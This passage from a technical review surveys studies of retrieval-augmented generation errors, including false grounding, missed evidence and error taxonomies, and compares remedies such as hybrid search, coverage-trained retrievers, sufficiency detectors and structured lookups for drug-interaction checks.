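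When the excerpt mentioned only the disease family, the models often picked a related disease. This can be false grounding, since a warning about "liver disease" doesn't single out cirrhosis. But it can also be sensible, because a warning about liver disease in general may well apply to a patient with cirrhosis. The scoring accepts only the disease that the question's makers took from PrimeKG.

On the 135 questions where the FDA label mentions the condition, replacing the prose with an excerpt from the label raised accuracy on contraindications from 40.0% to 55.8%. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points on the other 211 questions, so the gain over all 346 was only about 3 points. A working system would also have to find the right 1,800 characters in a long label. Rayeed and colleagues did this step themselves, at least for the prose excerpts, by cutting the text around any mention of the disease or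 its family.

### Errors that remain when every document is the right one

A system can look up each drug's official entry directly instead of ranking passages by similarity. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested this on 213 prescriptions that a Chinese hospital issued in October and November 2025. Their system matched each drug's code to an entry from its package insert and gave the entry to Qwen3-14B, which checked the prescription for problems. Every drug had an entry, and matching by code avoids retrieving a different drug with similar text, so the remaining errors should be reading errors.

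The model made false claims about 42 of the prescriptions without the entries and about 10 with them. False claims about drug interactions fell only from 16 to 8, while all the others (wrong doses and false indications) fell from 26 to 2. Most of the 8 interaction errors occurred in prescriptions with more than two drugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model extrapolates when the inserts for several drugs overlap. The number of drug pairs may also contribute, because two drugs form one pair and five form ten, which gives the model more chances to invent an interaction.

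None of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction, so the sample can't show whether the system would catch one. The count of false claims is probably too low, because the reviewers judged only the problems the model raised, not its reasons for approving a prescription. The system raised false alarms about 15 sound prescriptions, and the two junior pharmacists who worked with it dismissed 10 of these and accepted 5.

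### How much of the needed evidence reaches a medical answer

Many medical systems search a large collection by similarity, and such a search often fails to find what the answer needs. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, November 2025) reports an evaluation in which 18 medical experts followed the evidence from search to answer. The evaluation used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers used expert answers to derive 1,924 facts that adequate answers must contain. MedCPT, an embedding model for medical text, retrieved passages for each question. The experts then judged whether each of the top 16 passages supported each of the facts required for that question, making 30,784 judgements in total.

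| Top 16 passages | Patient questions (%) | Exam-style questions (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28.1 | 15.5 | 21.8 |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25 | 37 | 31 |
| Needed facts with support in some passage | 53.6 | 27.8 | 40.7 |

The experts judged only the passages that the search returned, so these figures don't separate failed searches from gaps in the collection.

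The answering models then left out more of the evidence by not citing it. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages retrieved. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 43% and 27%. The passages GPT-4o cited supported 31% of the needed facts, and those Llama cited supported 22%, compared with 41% for all the retrieved passages.

Kim and colleagues also compared each model's answers with and without retrieval. The table gives the percentage of needed facts that the answers included.

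| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, without retrieval | GPT-4o, with retrieval | Llama, without retrieval | Llama, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 | 66.8 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 | 56.4 | 46.7 | 39.4 |

When the search missed the evidence for a fact, both models were less likely to include that fact than when they were given no passages. Missed evidence therefore led the models to omit even facts they could state without retrieval. The contrast between cited and uncited evidence is harder to interpret, because a model that includes a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it.

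Retrieval also lowered the share of GPT-4o's responses that were factual from 68% to 62%, a drop of 12 responses out of 200. For Llama, the drop was only two responses. The experts agreed only moderately with each other about factuality, so small differences mean little.

One patient question was whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama used some of that material in its answer. In another case, GPT-4o's answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited used that dose but measured how the body processes the drug, not which dose is safe. The comic-book passages are about the wrong entity, while the ibuprofen study is about the right drug but addresses a different question. The audit sorts passages only into relevant and irrelevant, so it has no separate figure for false grounding.

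In a later revision of the study, the same kind of retrieval lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a stronger model, by 2.6 points on five sets of medical questions and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. Kim and colleagues also tried rewriting the queries and filtering out irrelevant passages. This raised Llama's accuracy on the clinical cases, but in the cases that experts checked, 36% of the passages it cited were still irrelevant. The search found nothing relevant for 6 of 27 cases, compared with 5 before the changes. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the search has improved.

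### Where errors begin

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the step that caused them. The researchers built a system that splits documents into chunks, retrieves and reranks the chunks, and generates answers. They ran it on DragonBall, a test set covering finance, law and medicine. Their taxonomy has 16 types of error: three in splitting, three in retrieval, two in reranking and eight in generation.

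Their example of "missed retrieval" is a multi-entity query about the financing activities of Vanguard Media Group in 2019 and Energex Corp. in 2021. The top-ranked passages were all about just one of the companies. The answer also presented Vanguard's purchase of a film studio as financing, when the company had raised $100 million.

The researchers labelled 377 errors by hand. They also built an automatic classifier and applied it to all 832 errors on the English questions.

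| Earliest step at fault | Labelled by hand | Automatic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 77 (20%) | 239 (29%) |
| Retrieval | 161 (43%) | 262 (31%) |
| Reranking | 46 (12%) | 59 (7%) |
| Generation | 93 (25%) | 272 (33%) |

The classifier assigned the same step as the human annotators for only 58% of the hand-labelled errors, and it attributed errors to generation more often than they did. The hand labels are probably more reliable, although they come from the researchers who designed the taxonomy. In both sets of labels, most errors began before the language model started writing. The classifier attributed only 34 of the 832 errors mainly to fabricated content.

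Each label gives the earliest step that went wrong. If the search misses a passage and the model then invents an answer instead of abstaining, the case counts as a retrieval error. The 25% of errors labeled as generation errors is therefore the minimum share in which the model did something wrong.

False grounding has no category of its own in this taxonomy. In one example, a system was asked which stock exchange lists a company called Retail Emporium. It should have abstained, but it answered "The New York Stock Exchange" because highly ranked but irrelevant passages mentioned New York. Leung and colleagues class this as a reranking error. They might class a similar mistake as low relevance or misinterpretation, depending on where the wrong passage entered the pipeline and what the model did with it.

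### Looking for missed documents in a live system

To count omissions, auditors normally need a list of the passages that each question requires. A company with millions of changing documents has no such list. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to look for omissions without one. The researchers, who work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, used it on two live systems that retrieve from private document collections.

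1. The system answers a question as usual.
2. A language model lists the topics in the answer, then adds any topics from the retrieved documents that the answer left out. It also records the names, numbers and dates in the question and answer.
3. The model writes five new questions about relevant topics that are not on the list. Each must contain one of the recorded names, numbers or dates, which keeps it from drifting off the subject.
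4. The system's own retriever searches for each new question and returns up to 50 documents.
5. A language model judges whether each new document adds a topic, repeats one or is irrelevant.
6. The process repeats until it finds nothing new, usually for no more than three rounds.

Because the retriever stays the same, the method can find only documents that some other query would retrieve. In Wei and colleagues' terms, it detects unasked evidence but not unreachable evidence. It also can't detect evidence that is missing from the collection.

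On MuSiQue, one of the test sets with known answers, the method reached a recall of 90% on chain questions after examining an average of 238 documents per question, while one search that combined keywords and embeddings reached 77% with 500 documents. Joshi and colleagues also deleted needed passages from the first search results for 91 questions, and the method recovered at least 98% of those passages. This was a fairly easy test, because searching with the original question had already ranked the passages in the top ten.

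The live systems searched about 123 million and 70 million passages, and the audit covered 200 real queries from each. Three people read 180 documents that the method had flagged, each for a different query, and judged that 73.9% added relevant information missing from the original answer. Because they read only flagged documents, this figure measures how often a flag was right, not how many omissions the method overlooked.

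Joshi and colleagues also report average "gap rates" of 0.991 and 0.955. They define the gap rate as the share of all listed topics that the first search failed to cover, but their counts for the larger system don't fit this definition. The reported rate is exactly 1 for 189 of its 200 queries, which would mean that the original answers to those queries contributed no topics. The other 11 queries could account for at most 550 topics, because the method stops at 50 per query, yet original answers supplied 1,101 of the 5,017 topics.

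The reported rates do match a different quantity, the share of missing topics that came from documents the first search had not returned. For the larger system, 3,884 of the 3,916 topics absent from the original answers (99.2%) came from such documents, and only 32 came from documents the system had already retrieved. The same calculation gives about 95% for the smaller system. The rates may measure this share, but the procedure makes a high share likely, since for the larger system it checked 10 retrieved documents per query for overlooked topics and then about 400 new ones.

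A flagged document also doesn't mean the original answer was wrong. In one example, a user asked why Tyler Technologies' share price had fallen. The answer covered budget cuts, missed earnings and analysts' downgrades. The audit added the company's plan to buy back shares, which is useful context, but the answer was sound without it.

The method is weakest on questions that ask for a list. It counts kinds of information, so a search that finds some instances of a topic is scored as covering the whole topic. If a user asked which drugs are unsafe in pregnancy and the search found 5 of 40, the audit could treat the topic as covered. For the same reason, if the question was about drug X's risks in pregnancy, the audit might accept a passage about drug Y's.

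### Real sources and misleading answers

An answer can also mislead when its sources are real and each statement is accurate. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, sent 178 health queries to Google's AI Overview and to Perplexity, an AI search engine. They used GPT-4o to check the answers for particular omissions and spot-checked its labels.

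Thirteen of the queries consisted only of the name of a disputed diagnosis, and Google and Perplexity mentioned the dispute in every answer to these. When the query asked for the condition's symptoms instead, Google mentioned the dispute in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%. The pages they drew on sometimes discussed the controversy even when the answer did not. In those cases the search had found the evidence, but the model left it out because the question was worded as if the diagnosis were accepted.

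The wording of a query also changed what the search found. For 28 medical procedures, Wong and colleagues asked both why the procedure is safe and why it is dangerous. They measured the overlap between the two sets of cited pages as

overlap = (pages cited in both answers) / (pages cited in either answer)

The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer cited ten pages, the two answers would share about three pages on Google and five on Perplexity. A worried patient and a hopeful one would therefore get largely different evidence about the same operation. Even when both answers cited the same page, they used different parts of it.

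Among answers about a procedure's complications, only 4% of Google's and 5% of Perplexity's mentioned how common the complications are, and 6% and 10% mentioned the procedure's benefits. Neither is strictly needed to answer a question about complications, and the study did not test how patients understood the answers. But a faithfulness check would pass a list of complications without either, even if the complications were rare.

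Legal research tools provide an older example, in which the cited source is real but doesn't apply. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial products on 202 questions between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or was "misgrounded", meaning it misread a source or cited one that doesn't apply. A faithful summary of a case from the wrong jurisdiction would therefore count as a hallucination. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on a third.

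In one test, Magesh and colleagues used the name of an invented judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and the tool offered a real case that another judge had decided. The document contains the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff was called William Luther, so they think its embedding was probably close to that of the invented name. Such errors are expected when the collection has no right answer, because similarity search still returns the nearest documents.

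Lexis+ AI also confused two legal rules with similar names. When asked about the "equity clean-up" doctrine, which lets a court decide related legal issues in the same case, it described the "clean hands" doctrine, which denies relief to people who have acted in bad faith, and cited a real case in support. LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free", which was true only in that the linked documents existed. The company has since replaced the version tested, so the 2024 rates don't measure current products.

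### Why the error rates can't be compared

The audits count different things.

| Audit | Share of what? | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, with package inserts | Prescriptions | A false claim about a problem | 4.7% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Questions | A false statement or an inapplicable source | 17% to 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o with retrieval | Responses | A response rated not factual | 38% |
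| Leung and colleagues | Errors | An error that began in retrieval | 43% |
| Joshi and colleagues | Flagged documents | New, relevant information | 73.9% |

Error rates for whole answers depend on the answers' length. If 2% of statements are false and errors are independent, an answer with 10 statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one false statement, and an answer with 20 has a 33% chance. The responses in Kim and colleagues' audit averaged about 20 statements. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which may explain part of Westlaw's higher error rate.

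Abstention can also hide large differences between systems. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates over all questions. But Practical Law declined to answer, or answered without citing support, 62% of the time, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. Nearly half of Practical Law's remaining answers were hallucinations, versus about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

One type of error can make up a larger share of the total simply because other errors disappear. Leung and colleagues changed how their system split documents and passed more passages to the model, and total errors fell from 832 to 534. Generation errors rose only slightly, from 272 to 288, but their share of the total rose from 33% to 54%.

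The error rates also depend on how the questions were chosen. Joshi and colleagues took questions from live traffic, and Liu and colleagues sampled prescriptions at random. Magesh and colleagues wrote some of their questions around false premises and overturned cases. The Korean contraindication checker's 42% miss rate applies only to dangerous drug pairs. The 7.8% rate of deceptive grounding in a deployed clinical system comes closest to measuring false grounding in ordinary use, because it counts evidence about the wrong drug separately from other errors.

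## Trials of remedies

Bang and colleagues' drug checker combined keyword search, embedding search and a reranker but still missed 21 of 50 dangerous drug pairs. Other researchers have tried retraining the retriever, splitting the question, labelling the passages, checking the evidence before answering and replacing the search with database queries. Few of them counted false grounding directly, so most of the evidence on these remedies comes from broader scores.

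### Training on more confusing wrong passages

Vargas, Valem and colleagues (June 2026), in *Beyond Topical Similarity*, tested a new way of choosing hard negatives for training an encoder. Their method, CERA, fine-tunes Contriever on clinical trial reports in which experts had marked the text that answers each question. The marked passage counts as right. The five other passages in the same report with the most subjective wording, as scored by a text-analysis program, count as wrong. Training then reduces

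loss = max(0, s⁻ − s⁺ + 0.2)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the question's cosine similarities with the right and the wrong passage. If the right passage scores 0.7 and the wrong one 0.6, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the right passage leads by 0.2.

On 1,916 questions, recall at 5 was 56%, compared with 43% after training on more conventional hard negatives. Recall at 1 rose from 12% to 20%. The training does not slow searching, but it requires expert labels.

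These results don't show whether CERA reduces confusion between drugs, because the retriever ranked passages from only one report at a time, so passages from trials of other drugs were never among the options. To train against false grounding, developers could use the matching passage from a report on a similar drug as a negative example. CERA's gain over conventional negatives is a reason to try this, but only indirect evidence that it would work.

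### Adding keyword search and a reranker

*From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, April 2026) compared search methods on 23,088 questions about company filings. A language model had rewritten the questions to include details such as the company's name and the year, so that each should have only one correct document among 7,318. The table gives recall as a percentage.

| Search | Recall at 1 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 |
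|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (text-embedding-3-large) | 24.8 | 58.7 | 70.3 |
| Keywords (BM25) | 29.3 | 64.4 | 73.5 |
| Both, merged | 30.8 | 69.5 | 80.1 |
| Both, merged and reranked | 47.2 | 81.6 | 86.1 |

To merge the two searches, the system gives each document the score

1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

A document ranked 1st by keywords and 30th by embeddings scores 0.0275, while one ranked 10th by both scores 0.0286. An exact match on a company's name can therefore rank below a document that is only a fair match by both methods. A reranker can correct this order.

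Reranking brought the largest gain, but a wrong document still ranked first for 53% of questions. Some of these errors were due to ambiguous questions, since human checkers found that only 84% of a sample had a single clear answer without their original document. Akarsu and colleagues did not count how often the top document came from the wrong company or year, which would have measured the risk of false grounding.

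Searching with an answer invented by a language model, instead of the question, lowered recall at 5 from 58.7% to 54.4%, a drop that Akarsu and colleagues attribute to the invented figures. Searching with three rewordings as well as the original question raised recall to 64.0%. They call this gain negligible, but they compare the result with BM25 rather than with the embedding search that the method uses.

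Reranking may take longer than the paper's estimate of about an hour for the whole benchmark at 300,000 tokens (word fragments) a minute. Reranking 50 documents of about 920 tokens each for every question means processing roughly 1.06 billion tokens, which would take about 59 hours at that rate, or nine seconds a question. Shorter passages would reduce this time.

Keyword search tends to do well when questions contain exact names. In *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (October 2026), the keyword method BM25 had a recall at 5 of 67% on questions about a named superconducting material, whose chemical formula is easy to match. *Hybrid Retrieval for Government Scheme Search in English and Marathi* (November 2026) scored searches by how near the top the first relevant result came, with a maximum of 1. BM25 scored 0.864, embeddings about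 0.66 and the best combination 0.879. But combining the two doesn't always help. On the general-knowledge questions in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (March 2026), embeddings alone returned an answer in the top five results slightly more often than the combination (16.3% against 14.9%).

*BM25 Wins at Scale* (July 2026) comes closer to measuring false grounding because its collection includes "traps", documents that resemble the right ones but are factually wrong. Across 90 questions, the top ten results of an embedding search contained 57 of the 431 right documents and 115 traps. BM25 scored higher than embedding search overall, even on reworded questions.

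### Training for coverage

Ju, Yang and colleagues (May 2026), in *Search for Coverage*, tried to reduce omission. They trained an encoder, CoveR, to prefer documents that answer many parts of a broad question. The training questions came from Bing searches such as "Why are gas prices spiking?", and GPT-4 had split each into sub-questions, for instance about supply and demand or about taxes. Llama 3.3 70B then rated from 0 to 5 how well each candidate document answered each sub-question. A document's coverage is

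coverage = (sub-questions answered with a rating of at least 4) / (all sub-questions)

Training treats documents that cover 50% to 75% of the sub-questions as right and documents that cover none as wrong. It also pulls each document's score for the whole question towards its average score for the sub-questions.

The table gives the average percentage of needed facts found in the top ten documents on three test sets. All four rows use the same small base model. In the last two rows, the system runs a separate search for each sub-question and merges the results.

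| Search | NeuCLIR (19 queries) | DUC04 (50 queries) | Multi-News (100 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, ordinary training | 55.4 | 58.4 | 51.8 |
| One query, coverage training | 66.9 | 62.7 | 59.0 |
| Ten sub-questions written by a model | 58.2 | 57.1 | 49.6 |
| The test's own sub-questions | 65.6 | 76.6 | 67.9 |

Coverage training helped on all three sets and doesn't slow down the search, but it required 24 million ratings from a large model. Qwen3-Embed 8B, a much larger encoder with no coverage training, did slightly better than CoveR on all three sets.

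CoveR may not help with comparisons of several drugs. If a question compares four drugs and each has its own notice, each notice covers only a quarter of the question, so none would count as right under the training rule. CoveR also scores each document separately, so the top ten could all repeat the same facts.

The last two rows show how much the results of splitting depend on the sub-questions. The test's own sub-questions cover exactly the facts being scored, so their results are roughly the best that splitting could achieve. The sub-questions written by Qwen2.5-7B lowered coverage on two of the three sets.

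### One search for each entity

Sub-questions should be easier to write when the question already names its entities. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (Lee and Lim, September 2026) describes DER-RAG, a system in which a language model first decides whether the question compares named things. If it does, the model writes all the sub-questions at once, each containing one of the names. Otherwise, it writes one sub-question at a time and inserts the name that the previous search found, so a search for "his wife" becomes a search for Frederick Douglass's wife.

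Searching for each drug separately prevents passages about drug A from pushing out the passage about drug B. AMER uses several query vectors for the same purpose, but the queries here are ordinary text and work with any retriever.

Lee and Lim tested their method with GPT-4o mini on 200 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, scoring answers by their word overlap with the correct answer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the method scored 64.4, compared with 59.2 when the model wrote every sub-question in advance. On HotpotQA, it scored lower than writing every sub-question in advance, 63.6 compared with 65.7. Both methods write the sub-questions for comparisons in advance, so the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA probably comes mostly from chains. Lee and Lim also report that treating comparisons like chains lowered scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

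Neither test compares separate searches with one combined search that returns the same number of passages. The potential gain from separate searches also varies between collections. In *StratRAG* (April 2026), a combined search found 88% of the needed documents in its top two results for comparison questions, though there were only 17 such questions. For comparisons of superconductors, a combined search had a recall at 5 of only 30%, which leaves far more room for improvement.

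DER-RAG makes eight to ten language-model calls per question, while the simplest RAG system makes one. Searching for each drug separately also wouldn't help answer whether drugs A and B interact, because nothing in a search for A alone would rank the warning about A and B above the warnings about A and other drugs.

### Labelling each sentence with its subject

Splitting documents into sentences can make false grounding more likely. A sentence that begins "He won the Academy Award" may be about Daniel Day-Lewis or Tom Hanks, and a model asked about one may give the date of the other's award. DER-RAG therefore puts the passage's main subject in front of each retrieved sentence before passing it to the language model.

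To separate this effect from that of the search, Lee and Lim gave the model the same passages with and without the labels. The labels raised the word-overlap score by 1.6 to 3.2 points on three test sets. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one changed by −0.5 to +2.0 points. The paper's introduction reports gains of 5 to 9 points in exact matches, but the detailed results do not support this. With an ordinary search, the word-overlap score rose by 3.0 to 9.5 points.

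Labeling takes little computation, since a model names each passage's subject only once, when the system indexes the collection. But every sentence in a passage gets the same label. If a report on drug X describes the side effects of a comparison drug, the system will label those side effects as X's, which is the kind of error the labels were meant to prevent.

### Naming what is missing

A system can also check its evidence before it answers and search again if something is missing. Li, Zou and colleagues (April 2026), in *S2G-RAG*, trained a small model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, to do this. It resembles the register of sub-questions that Wei and colleagues added to A-RAG, except that a separate model does the judging. For the question "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?", it works as follows:

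1. The judge reads the question and the evidence collected so far. At the start there is none, so the system runs a search.
2. A language model picks the useful sentences from the six documents found and copies them unchanged into the evidence. One of them names the director as Chris Columbus.
3. The judge decides that the evidence is still insufficient and describes the gap in fixed fields. The target is "Chris Columbus" and the missing attribute is his country of birth.
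4. The system adds these words to the original question and searches again.
5. When the judge finds the evidence sufficient, or after four searches, another model writes the answer.

On HotpotQA, with keyword search and Llama 3 8B writing the answers, the full system answered 43.3% of questions exactly right. Without the judge, it answered 27.5%. With an untrained judge, it answered 39.2%, so most of the benefit came from adding a judge rather than from training it. Average time per question was 1.61 seconds, compared with 0.38 seconds for a single search.

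By the end, the system had retrieved every needed document for only 53% of questions. It answers after the last search regardless of the judge's decision, so it can answer from incomplete evidence. Li and colleagues also warn that the fixed fields may not suit questions that join several entities. By default the system adds one gap to each query, so a comparison of four drugs with separate notices could use up all four searches.

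### Detecting insufficient evidence

Telling a model to abstain when evidence is missing often fails. Chen, Hua and Xiao (September 2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave this instruction to 12 models with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Chen, Hua and Xiao therefore built a detector, RINSE, that scores the question and passages before any model writes an answer. It adds up three scores:

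- how well the passages cover each part of the question, which it checks a few words at a time
- whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer
- whether the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after reading the passages together, resembles its state for sufficient evidence

The detector adjusts each score for the number of passages. It is meant to catch passages that name the right entity but lack the needed fact, as well as evidence scattered across several passages.

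A detector of insufficient evidence is difficult to test, because the way researchers remove evidence can reveal which sets are insufficient. For example, if they replace the notice for drug X with a text about football, a program that only counts the words each set shares with a question about the drug would identify the insufficient set without judging whether the evidence suffices.

Chen, Hua and Xiao tested detectors of insufficient evidence on pairs of cases, one with sufficient evidence and one without. A detector scores 1 if it always ranks the sufficient case higher, and 0.5 by guessing. Word overlap alone scored 0.993 when the insufficient case paired a passage with an unrelated question, but only 0.573 when it used an unanswerable question that people had written about the same passage. On HotpotQA, where they replaced a needed passage with a distractor, a similar count of important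 words scored 0.941. Adding the same 20 passages to both cases lowered that to 0.510.

Other clues were harder to remove. Even with the 20 extra passages, a classifier given only the passages, without the question, scored 0.743 on HotpotQA.

RINSE averaged 0.837 across six test sets, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier method that ran locally. When the researchers controlled for a surface cue on four of these sets, RINSE's score fell on three and rose slightly on the fourth. On one set, using only the number of passages gave a score of 0.891. RINSE's score on that set fell from 0.926 to 0.773 when both cases had the same number of passages.

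When asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.784. This comparison favours RINSE, because GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no and gave the same answer for both cases in 26% to 57% of pairs. Each tie counts as half a point, so a model that ties on 40% of pairs can score at most 0.8. On passages from real searches, the scores were closer, with RINSE at 0.813 and GPT-6 Luna at 0.800.

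The tests did not measure how well RINSE rejects a notice about a similar drug. RINSE also can't determine whether the answer will use the right evidence when the prompt contains both drugs' notices. That still requires something like the entity check Caruzzo and colleagues proposed.

### Querying records instead of searching text

Some facts are available as records with identifiers, so a system can retrieve them without a similarity search. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, September 2026) compared three ways of answering questions about American company filings, all using the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

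- For a database query, the model writes a query in the database language SQL, and then answers from the rows it returns.
- Vector search retrieves the eight passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, from a collection of 508,714.
- For graph search, the model writes a query that identifies the people or companies in question by their official numbers. Program code then fetches the linked records and text.

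Amin asked 20 questions three times with each method, which makes 180 attempts.

| Result | Database query | Vector search | Graph search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 36 | 9 | 50 |
| False statement | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Right names and topic, no correct citation | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Refused | 8 | 39 | 1 |
| Other failure | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Average time (seconds) | 10.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Tokens used | 144,068 | 118,185 | 520,929 |

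All six false statements confused people with the same surname. When Amin asked about the companies where Monica Lozano holds a role, the database query also matched Mariano and Santiago Lozano, and the answer included their companies. Amin had deliberately chosen surnames that several people shared, so the rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary questions would produce false statements. The database also held an official number for each person, and querying by that number would have avoided the error. The remedy is therefore to identify the person before looking anything up, whether or not the system uses a graph.

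Vector search often retrieved the wrong company's text. For a question about supply-chain risks at Moderna, it retrieved passages from companies such as NVIDIA and Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals. But the model refused to answer in 39 of the 60 attempts and made no statement that Amin counted as false. Each passage included its company's name, which probably helped, and the prompt included an instruction to answer only from the passages. Amin expects that filtering passages by company number would fix the search but did not test this.

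The count of false statements covers only answers that name a wrong company or cite a wrong filing. In one of its nine "other failures", graph search correctly gave Delaware as the most common place of incorporation for subsidiaries, but it put the number there at 2,415, which was one company's total. The true figure was 62,504. Graph search passed 6 of 15 attempts at counting questions like this, while database queries passed all 15.

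Amin wrote both the questions and the graph system, and there were only five questions of each type. The vector search also used a small, older encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so a better retriever might have narrowed the gap.

Records also have to be accurate. *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* used a program to extract materials and their properties from papers, then added these fields to the search. Recall at 5 was 39% with the fields and 41% without them. The researchers note that a wrong field can lower the right paper's rank.

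### A three-state lookup for drug pairs

The collection in Bang and colleagues' audit contained every dangerous pair in the test, so an exact lookup could in principle have found them all. Such a lookup might work like this:

1. Match each name in the question to one product in an official list. If several products match, ask which one the patient takes. If none does, return "not covered".
2. Replace each product with its active ingredients.
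3. Form every pair that takes one ingredient from each product, and put the two names in alphabetical order. "A with B" and "B with A" then become the same entry.
4. Look up each pair in the list of forbidden pairs, and in a record of the pairs that experts have assessed.
5. Return "listed" if any pair is forbidden. If none is forbidden but at least one was never assessed, return "not covered". Otherwise return "checked and not listed".

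Suppose product P contains ingredients a and b, Q contains c, R contains d, and S contains e. Experts have forbidden combining b with c and have assessed every pair of ingredients except those that include e.

| Question | Pairs to look up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P with Q | a–c, b–c | Listed |
| Q with P | a–c, b–c | Listed |
| P with R | a–d, b–d | Checked and not listed |
| P with S | a–e, b–e | Not covered |

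This removes errors caused by ranking. Near-identical entries can't displace the right one, and all the brand-name versions of a pair become one entry. The system also can't return a warning meant for another pair, provided it has identified both drugs correctly. Program code should return the result in fixed wording, because a language model can still misread the right documents, as Qwen3-14B did in Liu and colleagues' hospital trial.

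Name matching becomes the weak point. If the system identifies each drug correctly with probability n, and errors are independent, it identifies both with probability n². With n = 0.98, it would misidentify at least one drug in about 2 of 50 dangerous pairs. n would have to fall to about 0.76 for such errors to reach the audit's 42% miss rate. A wrong match can also produce false grounding, since the system would return a real entry for a drug the patient doesn't take. Showing the matched ingredients with the result would give a patient or pharmacist a chance to notice the mistake.

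An incomplete list causes a different error. Ryu and colleagues found patients taking combinations that are forbidden in international databases but missing from the Korean list. Both a lookup and a search would miss them. Adding warnings from other sources, such as FDA labels, could fill some gaps.

The result "checked and not listed" is accurate only if someone has checked. The 2,070 ingredients in the Korean programme form about 2.1 million pairs, and the official list had reached entry number 1,027 in 2019. Without a record of which other pairs experts assessed, the system can't distinguish a safe pair from one that nobody has examined, and should return "not covered" for both. Amin's company data have a similar gap, because companies may leave minor subsidiaries out of their filings, so a subsidiary missing from the records may still exist.

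### Whether stricter checks cost too many answers

Critics of stricter checks object mainly that they refuse questions the system could have answered and keep users waiting. The measurements support the first objection more than the second. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds for a typical question, though about one in 20 takes more than 600. Using it to decide whether to call the answering model reduces total generation time by 13%. S2G-RAG adds about a second, which would matter in a live conversation but hardly to a patient deciding whether to take two medicines together.

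Screening for insufficient evidence can cause needless refusals. Chen, Hua and Xiao used a detector, RINSE, to block questions from reaching their 12 models when the evidence looked insufficient. The share of questions answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. RINSE therefore prevented 12.5 unsupported answers per 100 questions with insufficient evidence, but also prevented 7.8 supported answers per 100 questions with sufficient evidence.

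Whether the detector is worthwhile depends on how often the search fails. If evidence is insufficient for half of all questions, the detector prevents about 6 unsupported answers per 100 questions and loses about 4 supported ones. If evidence is insufficient for only 10%, it prevents about 1 and loses 7. At that rate, it is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer does at least 5.6 times as much harm as a needless refusal. A false reassurance about a dangerous drug pair could easily meet that threshold, but a wrong trivia answer would not. Some unsupported answers are correct, which weakens the case for blocking them.

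When its judge finds the evidence incomplete, S2G-RAG searches again instead of refusing to answer, so an overly strict judge mostly adds time. The judge was strict on HotpotQA, where it accepted incomplete evidence for 6.44% of all questions and rejected complete evidence for 31.60%, according to Li and colleagues' chart. If only about half of the questions had complete evidence, as in their main test, the judge rejected more than half of the complete sets. Some of these rejections may have been right, because evidence was labeled "complete" if the system had found the needed documents, but the judge saw only the sentences extracted from them.

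Better retrieval can reduce both refusals and false statements. In Amin's comparison, the same language model refused 39 times with vector search and once with graph search, and made no false statements with either under Amin's definition. Most of the refusals were therefore due to the search. Loosening the model's instructions would not have supplied the missing evidence, and it might have led the model to answer from passages about the wrong company.

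Fewer refusals aren't always an improvement. When Amin gave the model a fuller description of the database, it answered many of the questions about people that it had previously refused, but it also made more false statements.
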